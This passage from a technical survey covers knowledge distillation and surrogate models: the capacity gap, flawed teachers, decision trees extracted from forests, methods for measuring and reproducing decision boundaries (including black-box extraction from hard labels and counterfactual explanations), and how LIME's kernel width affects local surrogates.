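| L-GATr-slim | 20,000 | 393 | 596 |
| L-GATr-slim | 1,800 | 358 | 416 |

Fidelity followed a similar pattern. Distillation brought surrogates with at least 16,000 parameters clearly closer to the target. It brought the smallest L-GATr-slim only a little closer, and the 1,200-parameter transformer no closer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the transformer's result to its capacity, although a training failure could also contribute. An even smaller transformer, which has 433 parameters and receives only an average over the particles in a jet, had a rejection of 10 with or without distillation. Capacity is the obvious explanation for that result.

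A target's parameter count is a poor guide to how small its surrogate can be. L-GATr-slim, with 1,800 parameters, was about as accurate as the weakest of the six targets, which has 2.1 million. L-GATr-slim's built-in symmetries probably help it in the same way that the extra x² input helps the linear classifier.

### Mistakes inherited and removed

Agarwal and colleagues also counted how many ordinary jets each 200,000-parameter surrogate wrongly accepted, separating those that the target rejected from those that it accepted too. These are the counts for the transformer surrogate with three of the targets:

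| Target | Surrogate's mistakes where the target is right: undistilled → distilled | Surrogate's mistakes where the target is wrong: undistilled → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest (ParT) | 185 → 87 | 329 → 372 |
| Intermediate (L-GATr) | 248 → 77 | 266 → 299 |
| Strongest (pretrained ParT) | 303 → 100 | 211 → 235 |

Distillation removed more of the surrogates' mistakes than it added. Across the 30 pairs, mistakes that the target didn't make fell by between 74 and 203, while mistakes shared with the target rose by between 6 and 67.

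Most of the shared mistakes didn't come from copying. The strongest target wrongly accepted about 310 ordinary jets, and the transformer surrogate accepted 211 of them even when trained without distillation, presumably because some ordinary jets are hard for any tagger to distinguish from top-quark jets. Distillation added more shared mistakes, and some of these were specific to the target. When two targets disagreed about an ordinary jet, a surrogate distilled from the target that accepted the jet was more likely to accept it too.

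Agarwal and colleagues sorted the jets of each class into ten equal groups by the probability the target gave the true class, to see where distillation changed the surrogates' predictions. In the groups where the target was most confident, the surrogates agreed with it even before distillation. In the other groups, distillation moved their average predictions towards the target's. This usually made the predictions more accurate, except for the top-quark jets with the lowest target confidence. The target misclassified about half of these jets, and a surrogate trained without distillation did better on them.

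### When a stronger target gives a worse surrogate

A more accurate target sometimes produces a worse surrogate, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found this effect in both the surrogate's accuracy and its fidelity to the target.

On ImageNet, an 18-layer surrogate had an error rate of 30.24% when trained without a target. When it was trained with targets of 18, 34 and 50 layers, its error rose to 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%, even though the targets' own error fell from 30.24% to 23.85% as they got larger.

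Cho and Hariharan tested fidelity by distilling CIFAR-10 targets of increasing width into narrow surrogates of the same depth. The table gives the share of test images on which each surrogate disagreed with its target.

| Target's width, relative to the surrogate | 28-layer surrogate | 16-layer surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.05% | 6.32% |
| 4 times | 4.53% | 6.52% |
| 6 times | 4.54% | 6.91% |
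| 8 times | 4.81% | 7.01% |

They concluded that the small surrogates couldn't represent what the large targets had learned. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because disagreement on the training images stayed below 2% and didn't rise steadily with width. Most of the disagreement appeared only on new images, where a shortage of training data could also have caused it.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, all aimed at improving the surrogate's accuracy. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) distils the target into a medium-sized model and then distils that model into the surrogate. Cho and Hariharan tried a similar sequence and found it no better than distilling directly from the large target. They got better surrogates by stopping the target's training early. On ImageNet, they also stopped distillation part-way and finished training on the true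 labels alone. With the 50-layer target, this reduced the surrogate's error from 30.95% to 29.35%, but the largest target still gave the worst surrogate.

The distillation loss may also partly explain why large targets can produce worse surrogates. The KL divergence between two soft labels has one part that compares the probabilities of the top class and another that compares how the models divide the rest among the other classes. The second part is multiplied by the total probability that the target gives to those other classes, so it almost disappears when the target is very confident. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) reports that a modified loss reduces the problem, which suggests that the surrogate's size isn't the only cause.

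Later work on language models tried to predict the best target for a given surrogate. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the surrogate's size determines the best target size, and tested this on small models before extrapolating to larger ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the target's size matters only because it affects how good the target is.

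Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is lower when it gives more probability to the token that actually follows. For ordinary training, they use the scaling law

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Their distillation law predicts the surrogate's loss from its size, the number of tokens in its training and the target's own loss. Two targets of different sizes with the same loss are equally useful.

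This law predicts how well the surrogate models real text, which corresponds to accuracy, but not fidelity, which Busbridge and colleagues measured separately. In all their experiments, the KL divergence between target and surrogate increased as the target improved. Their surrogates learned only from the target's probabilities, so training on true labels can't have caused this divergence. Up to a point, a better target still lowered the surrogate's loss, so the surrogate became more accurate but less faithful. Beyond that point, improving the target raised the surrogate's loss too.

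They describe the capacity gap as a difference in learning capacity, which includes what a model can represent and how well training finds it. A difference in size is a special case. This fits the jet-tagging results, in which stronger targets almost always gave more accurate surrogates, even though the targets were about 3 to 14 times as large as the 200,000-parameter surrogates.

The scaling law also shows when distillation works better than ordinary training. If a target already exists, distillation is better up to an amount of computation that grows with the surrogate's size. If someone has to train a target just to make one surrogate, ordinary training works better for the same computation.

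### A faithful copy of a flawed target

A surrogate can also perform badly because its target missed part of the task, and enlarging the surrogate then won't help much. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* analyses this with three small networks, which represent the true task t₀, the target t and the surrogate s. The true task depends on a hidden factor that the target can't represent. A house-price model with no information about flooding would have a similar limitation.

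The surrogate's updates depend only on t − s. Making the hidden factor stronger therefore leaves its training and its imitation error, ½E[(t − s)²], exactly the same. Its error on the true task, ½E[(t₀ − s)²], gets steadily worse. The gap between the two errors is

Δ = ½E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

where E is the average over inputs. If the surrogate copies the target perfectly, the second term is zero and the gap equals the target's own error.

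In the numerical results, the imitation error for the most complex task fell from about 0.34 with a single-unit surrogate to about 0.09 with larger ones. At the strongest setting of the hidden factor, the gap for that task was about 0.27 and hardly changed with the surrogate's size. A large imitation error with a small gap suggests that the surrogate is too small, and the reverse suggests that the target is flawed.

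The analysis assumes that the surrogate never sees the true labels. Adding them to the loss could teach it about the hidden factor but make it less faithful to the target. The result also depends on the target missing a whole factor. Earlier studies of simpler models found that a surrogate can outperform its target when the target's errors are random, because training averages them out.

### Trees extracted from larger models

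Decision trees are an extreme case of a small surrogate. Their internal nodes test features, and their leaves give answers. People usually extract a tree from a complex model because a small tree is easy to read, so the number of nodes matters more than the compute needed to run it.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built each tree by querying the target as the tree grew. At each node, their method generates new inputs that would reach that node, gets the target's outputs for them and chooses the test that best separates those outputs. Generating new inputs is most useful deep in the tree, where little of the original data remains. One of their targets was a diabetes-risk model trained on 404 patients, and a 31-node tree with 16 leaves would average about 25 of those patients per leaf.

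Their trees had higher fidelity than two older kinds of tree at every size they tried, for the diabetes model and for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. On three other medical datasets, fidelity, measured by F1 score, ranged from 0.84 to 0.997. An F1 score of 1 means the tree reproduces all the target's answers.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, put a linear model in each leaf and measured how fidelity changes with the number of leaves. One target approximated the function

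x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃

with each input between −1 and 1. A single linear model can't represent the product x₂x₃. If a tree divides the range of x₃ into k equal slices and fits a linear model in each, it misses a share 0.15/k² of the variance in the target's output. The formula gives a fidelity of 0.963 for two leaves and 0.9994 for sixteen, measured as R², the share of variance reproduced. Herbinger and colleagues measured 0.963 with an average of about two leaves and 0.9993 with about sixteen. The surrogates were therefore close to the limit set by their size, but a tree with sixteen leaves is much harder to read than one with two.

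Another of their test functions was exactly linear within each of four regions, so four leaves were enough. Two of the four tree-building methods found trees with four leaves. The other two split on a less useful feature and produced trees with many more leaves and lower fidelity. Their failure therefore came from how they built the trees.

A single decision tree can exactly reproduce any random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees. One way to build it is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf then determines every tree's vote. Merging branches that give the same answer can make this tree much smaller.

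For example, suppose a forest has three trees, each of which votes yes or no by testing a different feature, and the majority wins. A single tree with 11 nodes can match the forest on every input by testing the first two features, then testing the third only if the first two votes disagree. If the votes are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the best 3-node tree agrees with the forest on 75% of inputs and the best 7-node tree on 87.5%.

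*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest single decision tree that exactly reproduces a forest's predictions. The algorithm needs access to the forest's trees, which an outsider can't see, but Khouna and colleagues' query method can recover an exact copy without them. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard and that its depth can reach the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees.

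A single tree that exactly copies a forest can be far too large to read. A forest that tests ten features at five thresholds each can divide the input space into 6¹⁰ boxes, or about 60 million, and in the worst case few of them can be merged. In experiments on six datasets, *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* found that pruning the exact trees made them much simpler without making their predictions worse. But if pruning changes any answer, the tree is no longer an exact copy of the forest.

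## How well decision boundaries are reproduced

A surrogate can match its target's predictions on almost every test input and still have a different decision boundary, because few test inputs lie near the boundary.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, one normally distributed around 0 and the other around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target switches from the first class to the second at 5, and the surrogate switches at 7. They disagree only on numbers between 5 and 7, which are rare, so they agree on 99.93% of inputs. A test on 10,000 inputs would show about seven disagreements, even though the surrogate's threshold is off by a fifth of the distance between the class means. Agreement would be 80% if the test inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 50% if they were spread evenly from 4 to 6.

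The same shortage affects training. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020) point out in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* that a copy trained on inputs like the target's own data may behave completely differently from the target around a boundary where such data are scarce. In the example, a transfer set of 100 typical numbers would usually contain none between 3 and 7, so with hard labels any threshold in that gap would fit the set perfectly.

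### Measuring boundary similarity

An image classifier's boundary runs through thousands of dimensions, so researchers compare slices of it or measure distances to it.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, use a slicing method that Somepalli and colleagues introduced the same year. It takes three random images x₁, x₂ and x₃ and considers the plane that passes through them. Every point on the plane is itself an image,

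x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

and setting a and b to one third gives an equal blend of all three. Both models classify many points on the plane. Colouring each point by its predicted class produces a map for each model, with boundaries where the colours meet. The similarity score is the overlap between the two maps, calculated as intersection over union and averaged over 50 planes. Identical maps score 1. The method needs only hard labels, so it works on a black box, but a grid of 50 by 50 points on each plane would take 125,000 queries.

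Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, measure distances instead. For each test image and every other class, they look for a small change that moves the image just across the target's boundary, then do the same for the surrogate. One score is the length of the shorter change divided by that of the longer one. Another is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way. In the example with two thresholds, an input at 10 is 5 away from the target's threshold and 3 away from the surrogate's, so its length score is 0.6. An input at 0 scores 0.71. The two models agree 99.93% of the time, but their average length score on these two inputs is about 0.66.

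Both measures have limitations. The planes contain only blends of the chosen images, and the boundary closest to an image probably lies in some other direction. The distance scores cover that direction, but Heo and colleagues find it using the gradients of both models, and an outsider doesn't have the target's gradients.

### Distilled and independently trained surrogates

Ojha and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect a surrogate trained on soft labels to reproduce the target's boundary. A linear classifier computes a score whose sign gives the class and whose size is proportional to the distance from the boundary. A hard label gives only the sign, but a soft label gives the score itself, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could copy logistic regressions exactly. If each training point is drawn with a circle whose radius is its distance from the target's boundary, the surrogate's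 boundary has to touch every circle, whereas with hard labels it only has to pass each point on the correct side. For a classifier that separates numbers at a threshold of 5, soft labels for 0 and 10 would be enough to locate the threshold exactly.

In a deep network, the score isn't proportional to the distance, so the argument is only suggestive there. Ojha and colleagues tested it on a target trained to classify three kinds of digit images: the original grey MNIST images, the same digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and MNIST-M, which has the digits on patches of photographs. The surrogates had the target's architecture but were trained only on the grey images. One learned from the true labels alone, and the others also learned from the target. The table gives each surrogate's boundary similarity to the target.

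| Images defining the planes | True labels only | Matching probabilities | Matching a middle layer | Contrastive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured digits | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| MNIST-M | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

Probability matching is the only one of the three methods that can be used on a black box, because the other two use the target's internal features. On grey digits it raised the similarity by 0.023, about a quarter of the gap between the undistilled surrogate's score and a perfect one. The gain was 0.256 on coloured digits (44% of the gap) and 0.118 on MNIST-M (22%). The fact that similarity rose on all three supports the geometric argument, but the distilled surrogate's boundaries were still far from the target's on both kinds of image it hadn't seen.

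Some of the gain on unseen images probably came from the distilled surrogates becoming more accurate on coloured digits, which would have moved their maps closer to those of any good digit classifier. A control surrogate distilled from a second, independently trained target would have helped to separate this effect from closer copying of the original target.

In experiments with ImageNet photographs, distillation hardly changed how often a surrogate agreed with its target on ordinary test images, where even independently trained networks agreed at least 75% of the time. Agreement rose much more on altered images. With some distillation methods, one pair's agreement on pictures reduced to their edges rose from 12% to 30% or more. Testing only on ordinary photographs would have suggested that distillation transferred almost nothing.

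Ojha and colleagues also tested the decision boundary near individual photographs. They made adversarial examples that fooled a 50-layer target and tried them on 18-layer surrogates. The examples fooled an independently trained surrogate 44.2% of the time and distilled ones 48% to 52% of the time. In a check with a different pair of networks, adversarial examples made for an unrelated model fooled distilled and independent surrogates about equally often, so distillation hadn't made the surrogates easier to fool in general. But the increase from distillation was only 4 to 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the target was a transformer and the surrogate a convolutional network.

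### Blends of two images

Blending two images is a simple way to reach a boundary without knowing where it is. If a photograph of a cat gradually turns into one of a truck, the target's prediction has to change somewhere along the way.

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four large CIFAR-100 classifiers into a small network with about 2.6 million parameters. They trained the small network only on the target's soft labels for blended images, at temperature 2. They then measured the KL divergence from target to surrogate on real images and on blends.

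| Target | Real images | Blends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.055 | 0.216 | 3.9 |
| ResNet152V2 | 0.071 | 0.469 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.039 | 0.320 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.040 | 0.821 | 20.5 |

The match was about 4 to 20 times worse on blends, even though the surrogates, unlike the targets, had trained on blends. The targets' outputs on blends were erratic. If a model's output changed in proportion to the mixture, its prediction for an even blend of a cat image and a truck image would be the average of its predictions for the two. All four targets departed from this pattern, most strongly for even blends, and every surrogate departed from it less than its target did.

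Medina and colleagues conclude that the surrogates learned something beyond imitation. A simpler explanation is that a small network couldn't fit the target's abrupt changes and averaged over them. In either case, the surrogate's outputs change more gradually between images than the target's. This didn't hurt accuracy on real images. With ConvNeXt-Large as the target, the surrogate reached 86.3% when distilled on blends and 82.8% with ordinary distillation. The table reports KL divergences, which don't show how often the two models predicted different classes.

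### Training on points pushed to the boundary

If ordinary inputs provide little information about the boundary, the transfer set could include points close to it. Heo and colleagues use the target's gradients to make such points from training images. Their method therefore doesn't work on a black box, but it gives an idea of how much boundary points can help.

The method starts with an image that both models classify correctly and picks a rival class, favouring classes with the highest probabilities under the target. The difference between the target's scores for the two classes is positive on the image's side of the boundary, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The method changes the image in the direction that reduces this difference fastest. Each step is proportional to the remaining difference plus a small constant, so the steps shrink as the image approaches the boundary but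 still carry it across. The method stops once the difference turns negative. It discards the image if a third class scores highest or if the image hasn't crossed the boundary after ten steps. The surrogate then trains on the target's soft labels for these images as well as on the originals.

On CIFAR-10, each batch of 256 included up to 64 images pushed toward the decision boundary, and a training run could take 7.5 million gradient steps. The target was 92.55% accurate. With ordinary distillation, surrogates with 8, 14 and 20 layers were 86.66%, 89.75% and 90.77% accurate, and the boundary images added 0.66, 0.59 and 0.46 percentage points. For the 8-layer surrogate, random noise in place of the push added only 0.07 points, so most of its gain came from where the images lay relative to the boundary.

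Heo and colleagues applied their two distance scores but didn't report fidelity. Ordinary distillation made the surrogate's distances to the boundary more like the target's but had little effect on the directions. Training on boundary images brought both closer to the target's.

### Soft labels rebuilt from distances

A target that returns only hard labels still reveals where its boundary is, since a series of queries can find the point at which its answer changes. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, uses this to construct the soft labels that such a target withholds:

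1. **Choose directions.** Take a training image and a sample of images from every other class, usually 100 per class.
2. **Find the boundary.** Move from the training image towards each of the others, and use binary search to locate the point where the target's answer changes to the other class.
3. **Look for a closer point.** Try 200 small random changes around that point to estimate which way the boundary faces, move accordingly and search again. This step is optional.
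4. **Convert distances to probabilities.** Give nearby classes higher logits than distant ones, then apply softmax.

If rₙ is the shortest distance found to class n, and S is the sum of 1/rₙ over all classes except the image's own, then each other class n gets a logit of (1/rₙ)/S² and the image's own class gets 1/S. With two other classes at distances 2 and 4, the three logits are 1.33, 0.89 and 0.44. At the temperature of 0.3 that Wang used, they give probabilities of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04. Doubling both distances raises the top probability to 0.95. These numbers rank the classes by how close their boundaries are, but they aren't the target's own probabilities.

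Wang reports that the binary search takes about 100 queries, or 1,000 to 20,000 with the optional step, apparently for each image. Labelling the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would then take between 5 million and 1 billion queries. The table gives the accuracy of three surrogates, each trained on true labels plus one kind of soft label.

| Source of the soft labels | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 102 kinds of flower |
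|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.21% | 77.28% | 92.18% |
| Target's own probabilities | 90.82% | 77.81% | 94.05% |
| Distances to images of other classes | 90.86% | 77.66% | 93.18% |
| Distances to the boundary, binary search only | 90.68% | 77.92% | 93.30% |
| Distances to the boundary, with the optional step | 91.45% | 78.30% | 93.77% |

Distances between images, which require no queries, produced 37% to 63% of the gain from the most carefully measured boundary distances. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which classes resemble each other, which doesn't require the target. On two of the three tasks, surrogates trained on the rebuilt labels were also more accurate than those trained on the target's own probabilities. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the surrogates' boundaries were closer to the target's, and Wang's main results don't include fidelity. Wang also chose the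 number of queries by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the result in the last row.

The method uses no training images. It starts from random noise and repeatedly moves it away from the target's decision boundary, on the assumption that real training images lie further from the boundary than noise does. The resulting surrogates were 96.5% accurate on MNIST but only 59.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, where the target was 79.3% accurate.

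### Learning the distance itself

Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, skip the soft labels and train the surrogate to predict the distance. Their targets have two classes, −1 and +1, and return only the label f(x). Each query point gets the value

ℓ(x) = f(x) · ξ(x)^α

where ξ(x) is the distance to the nearest point with the other label. When α is 1, this is the signed distance, which is positive on one side of the boundary, negative on the other and zero on the boundary itself. When α is 0, it is just the hard label. The surrogate learns these values by regression, and the sign of its output is its answer.

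A hard label jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary, whereas signed distance changes gradually. Jiménez and Pujol prove that its values at two points differ by at most twice the distance between the points. In the example with two thresholds, the target's signed distance is −5 at 0 and 5 at 10. A straight line through these values crosses zero at 5, so two measured distances would be enough to find the target's threshold.

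Jiménez and Pujol measure distances to the decision boundary in two ways, neither of which needs real data. The first surrounds each query point with a cloud of m random points, finds the nearest one with the other label, and repeats the search around that point with a smaller cloud. Labelling n points with up to k rounds of search takes at most n(km + 1) queries. The second uses clusters, each with a small inner cloud and a large outer cloud. Within a cluster, it searches the same outer points for each inner point's nearest neighbour with the other label. For 1,000 points, the individual search takes about 5 million queries with clouds of 1,000 and five rounds, while ten clusters, each with 100 inner and 1,000 outer points, take 11,000.

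The detailed results are mixed, although the abstract reports consistent improvements in fidelity. The table shows how often medium-sized neural networks disagreed with the random forests they copied, on evenly spread inputs and with the largest number of training points. The signed distances came from the cluster method, with α = 1.

| Task | Input features | Hard labels | Signed distances |
|---|---|---|---|
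| Overlapping groups (artificial) | 2 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| Two spirals (artificial) | 2 | 1.73% | 1.32% |
| Irregular blobs (artificial) | 2 | 4.75% | 4.44% |
| Rice varieties | 7 | 2.10% | 2.30% |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 4.93% | 6.13% |
| Sonar echoes | 60 | 10.21% | 14.40% |

Signed distances helped with the spirals and blobs, but hard labels gave closer copies on all three real tasks. Distances are harder to measure with more features, because a random cloud of points rarely contains one in the direction of the nearest boundary. The average error in the surrogates' predicted distances was at most 0.04 on the two-feature tasks and more than 0.4 on the sonar task.

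Averaged over all tasks and targets, with a million training points, using signed distances instead of hard labels increased disagreement with the target by 4% to 8% for neural-network surrogates and by 60% for surrogates built from gradient-boosted trees. With the best α for each case, signed distances reduced the neural networks' disagreement by 2% to 4%, but someone making a copy wouldn't know the best α in advance. Signed distances did better with small and medium numbers of training points. These comparisons count only the points that the surrogates trained on, not the outer-cloud queries also needed to measure distances.

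At α = 1, the neural-network surrogates made 7% to 17% fewer errors on the real task than hard-label copies. Signed distances smooth out small irregularities in the target's boundary. This improves accuracy if the irregularities are mistakes, but makes the copy less faithful.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some services give customers a counterfactual explanation, which is an input close to the original that receives a different answer from the model. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might add that it would have approved the applicant with a salary $500 higher and a credit score 100 points higher. The methods of Wang and of Jiménez and Pujol use many queries to find such points, but these services return one directly. Khouna and colleagues' exact recovery of decision trees relies on counterfactual explanations.

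Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to study surrogates trained on counterfactuals, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. They added each query and its counterfactual to the transfer set, each with the label the target model gave it, and reported high fidelity with few queries.

Training a surrogate on queries paired with their counterfactuals can shift its decision boundary away from the target's, according to *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022). For example, if the target's threshold is 5, a query at 0 might return a counterfactual at 5.1. A surrogate trained to separate the two points confidently will put its own threshold about halfway between them, near 2.55, because the labels don't include how close each point is to the target's boundary. More queries reduce the shift because some happen to fall close to the boundary on the side opposite the counterfactual.

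Asking the service for counterfactuals that the target classifies with high confidence doesn't help much. A neural network's confidence tends to rise sharply near the boundary, so even a counterfactual with 90% probability can lie close to it.

Wang and colleagues' method, DualCF, sends the counterfactual back to the service as a new query. In the example, querying 5.1 might return 4.9. The surrogate trains on both points, which are equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, and puts its threshold at 5. For a linear target, two such points determine the boundary exactly, whatever the number of input features, because the boundary passes through their midpoint and is perpendicular to the line joining them. This holds only if the service searches straight towards the boundary and stops at the same confidence on both sides.

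There is no such guarantee for neural-network targets. On two artificial and three real datasets, DualCF gave higher agreement than training on queries and their counterfactuals when queries were few, and its results varied less between runs. The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. Each starting input requires two calls to the service, so a fair comparison has to count both.

Real counterfactuals aren't always close to the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues give an example from an income classifier, in which one counterfactual gave a person with no capital gains a doctorate and $33,703 in gains, and cut their working week from 40 hours to 39. The software that produced it can return several varied counterfactuals for each query. Someone copying the model can learn more about it from a varied set, but some of the counterfactuals will lie further away than necessary.

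DualCF also needs the service to explain both favourable and unfavourable answers, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon. A bank that explained only its refusals would never return the second counterfactual. A surrogate trained on refused applicants and their counterfactuals would tend to approve people whom the bank would refuse, unless enough of the applicants in the training data had only just missed approval.

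## Surrogates fitted to the neighbourhood of one input

Some uses of a surrogate concern a single input. A bank's customer might want to know why the target rejected their loan application, and a security tester might want to know whether a small change to one photograph would make the target misclassify it. A local surrogate has to match the target only near that input, so it can be much simpler than a surrogate for the whole input space.

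Any smooth boundary looks straighter in a smaller region, so a straight line can copy it more closely there. In the earlier example, the best straight-line copy of the curve y = x² disagreed with the target on 12.5% of points in the square from −1 to 1. If the square runs from −r to r, the best line disagrees on 12.5% × r of points, which is 1.25% when r is 0.1. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and Laugel, 2021) makes the same point about explanations, that a surrogate simpler than its target can stay faithful only if it has less to model.

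A random forest compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its decision boundary is a staircase. In a square centred on one of the corners, the best straight line disagrees with the forest on 8.3% of points, however small the square is.

### LIME and the width of its kernel

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is probably the best-known way to build a local surrogate. LIME makes thousands of altered versions of an input x, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and sends them to the target f. It then chooses a linear surrogate g that makes this loss small:

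L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered inputs z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words or patches remain. The weight π makes the surrogate local:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. An altered input at distance σ from x has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has 0.018. LIME also limits how many features g can use, so that people can read the result. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the target is highly non-linear even close to x.

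The choice of σ can reverse the sign of the surrogate's slope. Suppose the input x is a single number, 0, and LIME queries four points around it. The target's probability of "yes" is 0.1 at −3, 0.6 at −1, 0.4 at 1 and 0.9 at 3. Close to x the probability falls as the input grows, but over the wider range it rises. Because the points are symmetric around x, the slope of the weighted fit is Σ π(z)·z·f(z) / Σ π(z)·z².

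| Kernel width σ | Surrogate's slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.099 |
| 1.79 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.102 |

With a width of 1, the surrogate gives the target's class at −1 and 1 and the wrong class at −3 and 3. With a width of 2 or more, it does the reverse. At a width of 1.79, the two effects cancel and the feature drops out of the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that an unlucky width can hide an important feature this way, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports surrogate coefficients that changed sign with the width when explaining a model trained on wine measurements.

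LIME's default width for tables of data is so large that the weights do little. The default version divides each feature's range into four bins and calculates a sample's weight from the number of features that fall in a different bin from x. With d features, the weight is

exp(−(features in a different bin) / (1.5 · d))

so a sample that differs from x in every feature still has a weight of 0.51. A typical sample, which differs in three quarters of them, has 0.61. As *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out, weighting every sample equally would give nearly the same surrogate when the width is large. The bins also mean that any two inputs in the same bins get the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise, even if the target treats them differently.

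Researchers disagree about whether this default width is a fault. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths because the coefficients are stable there, whereas at very small widths they all shrink to zero. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that a surrogate with such a wide kernel isn't really local. Both effects are real, and the conflict between them comes from where LIME takes its samples.

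### Where the samples fall

For tabular data, LIME's software draws samples from across the whole range of the data and uses the weights to favour those near x. Hardly any samples are near x when there are many features. Suppose each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, x is at the mean, and σ is 0.5. The weights of 5,000 samples then add up to about 556 on average with two features, and about 0.003 with 13. With 13 features, the few nearest samples dominate the fit, and they can't determine 13 slopes reliably.

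In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) showed the consequences on an artificial task with two interlocking crescents of points and a random forest as the target. LIME's boundaries for three inputs had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. The surrogates were less faithful close to the input than over a large area, even though a local surrogate is meant to match the model close to the input.

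They tried two remedies. The first, LIME-K, is LIME with a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset. The second, their own method Local Surrogate, searches outwards from x in growing spheres until it finds a point where the target's answer changes. It then samples evenly around that point instead of around x, so the samples include both classes. The table gives fidelity in a small sphere around x as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the two classes.

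| Task | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel was nearly enough on the crescents, which have two features. On the four real tasks, which have more features, narrowing the kernel changed the score by at most 0.03, while moving the samples raised it by 0.10 to 0.18.

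Shrestha and colleagues separated the effect of sampling from the effect of the surrogate's form by comparing LIME, LEMON and their own method, HF-LIME. LIME and LEMON both fit a linear surrogate, but LEMON draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood. HF-LIME samples as LEMON does but fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the target's and surrogate's probabilities on 50,000 new points in the neighbourhood.

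| Kernel width | Wine, neural network: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Liver disease, naive Bayes: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.449 | 0.295 | 0.147 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| LIME's default | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

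Across all five datasets and three kinds of target, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's on average, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Better sampling therefore helped even though the surrogate stayed linear. LIME's error of 0.811 is higher than that of a surrogate that always outputs 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5.

The error usually grows with the width, as on the wine data, but on the liver data it falls as the width increases beyond 0.3. The naive Bayes target probably gives nearly the same probability almost everywhere in a very wide region, so it is easy to copy there. This can also happen in small regions. If the target's output hardly changes within a neighbourhood, even a surrogate that returns a constant will have a small error.

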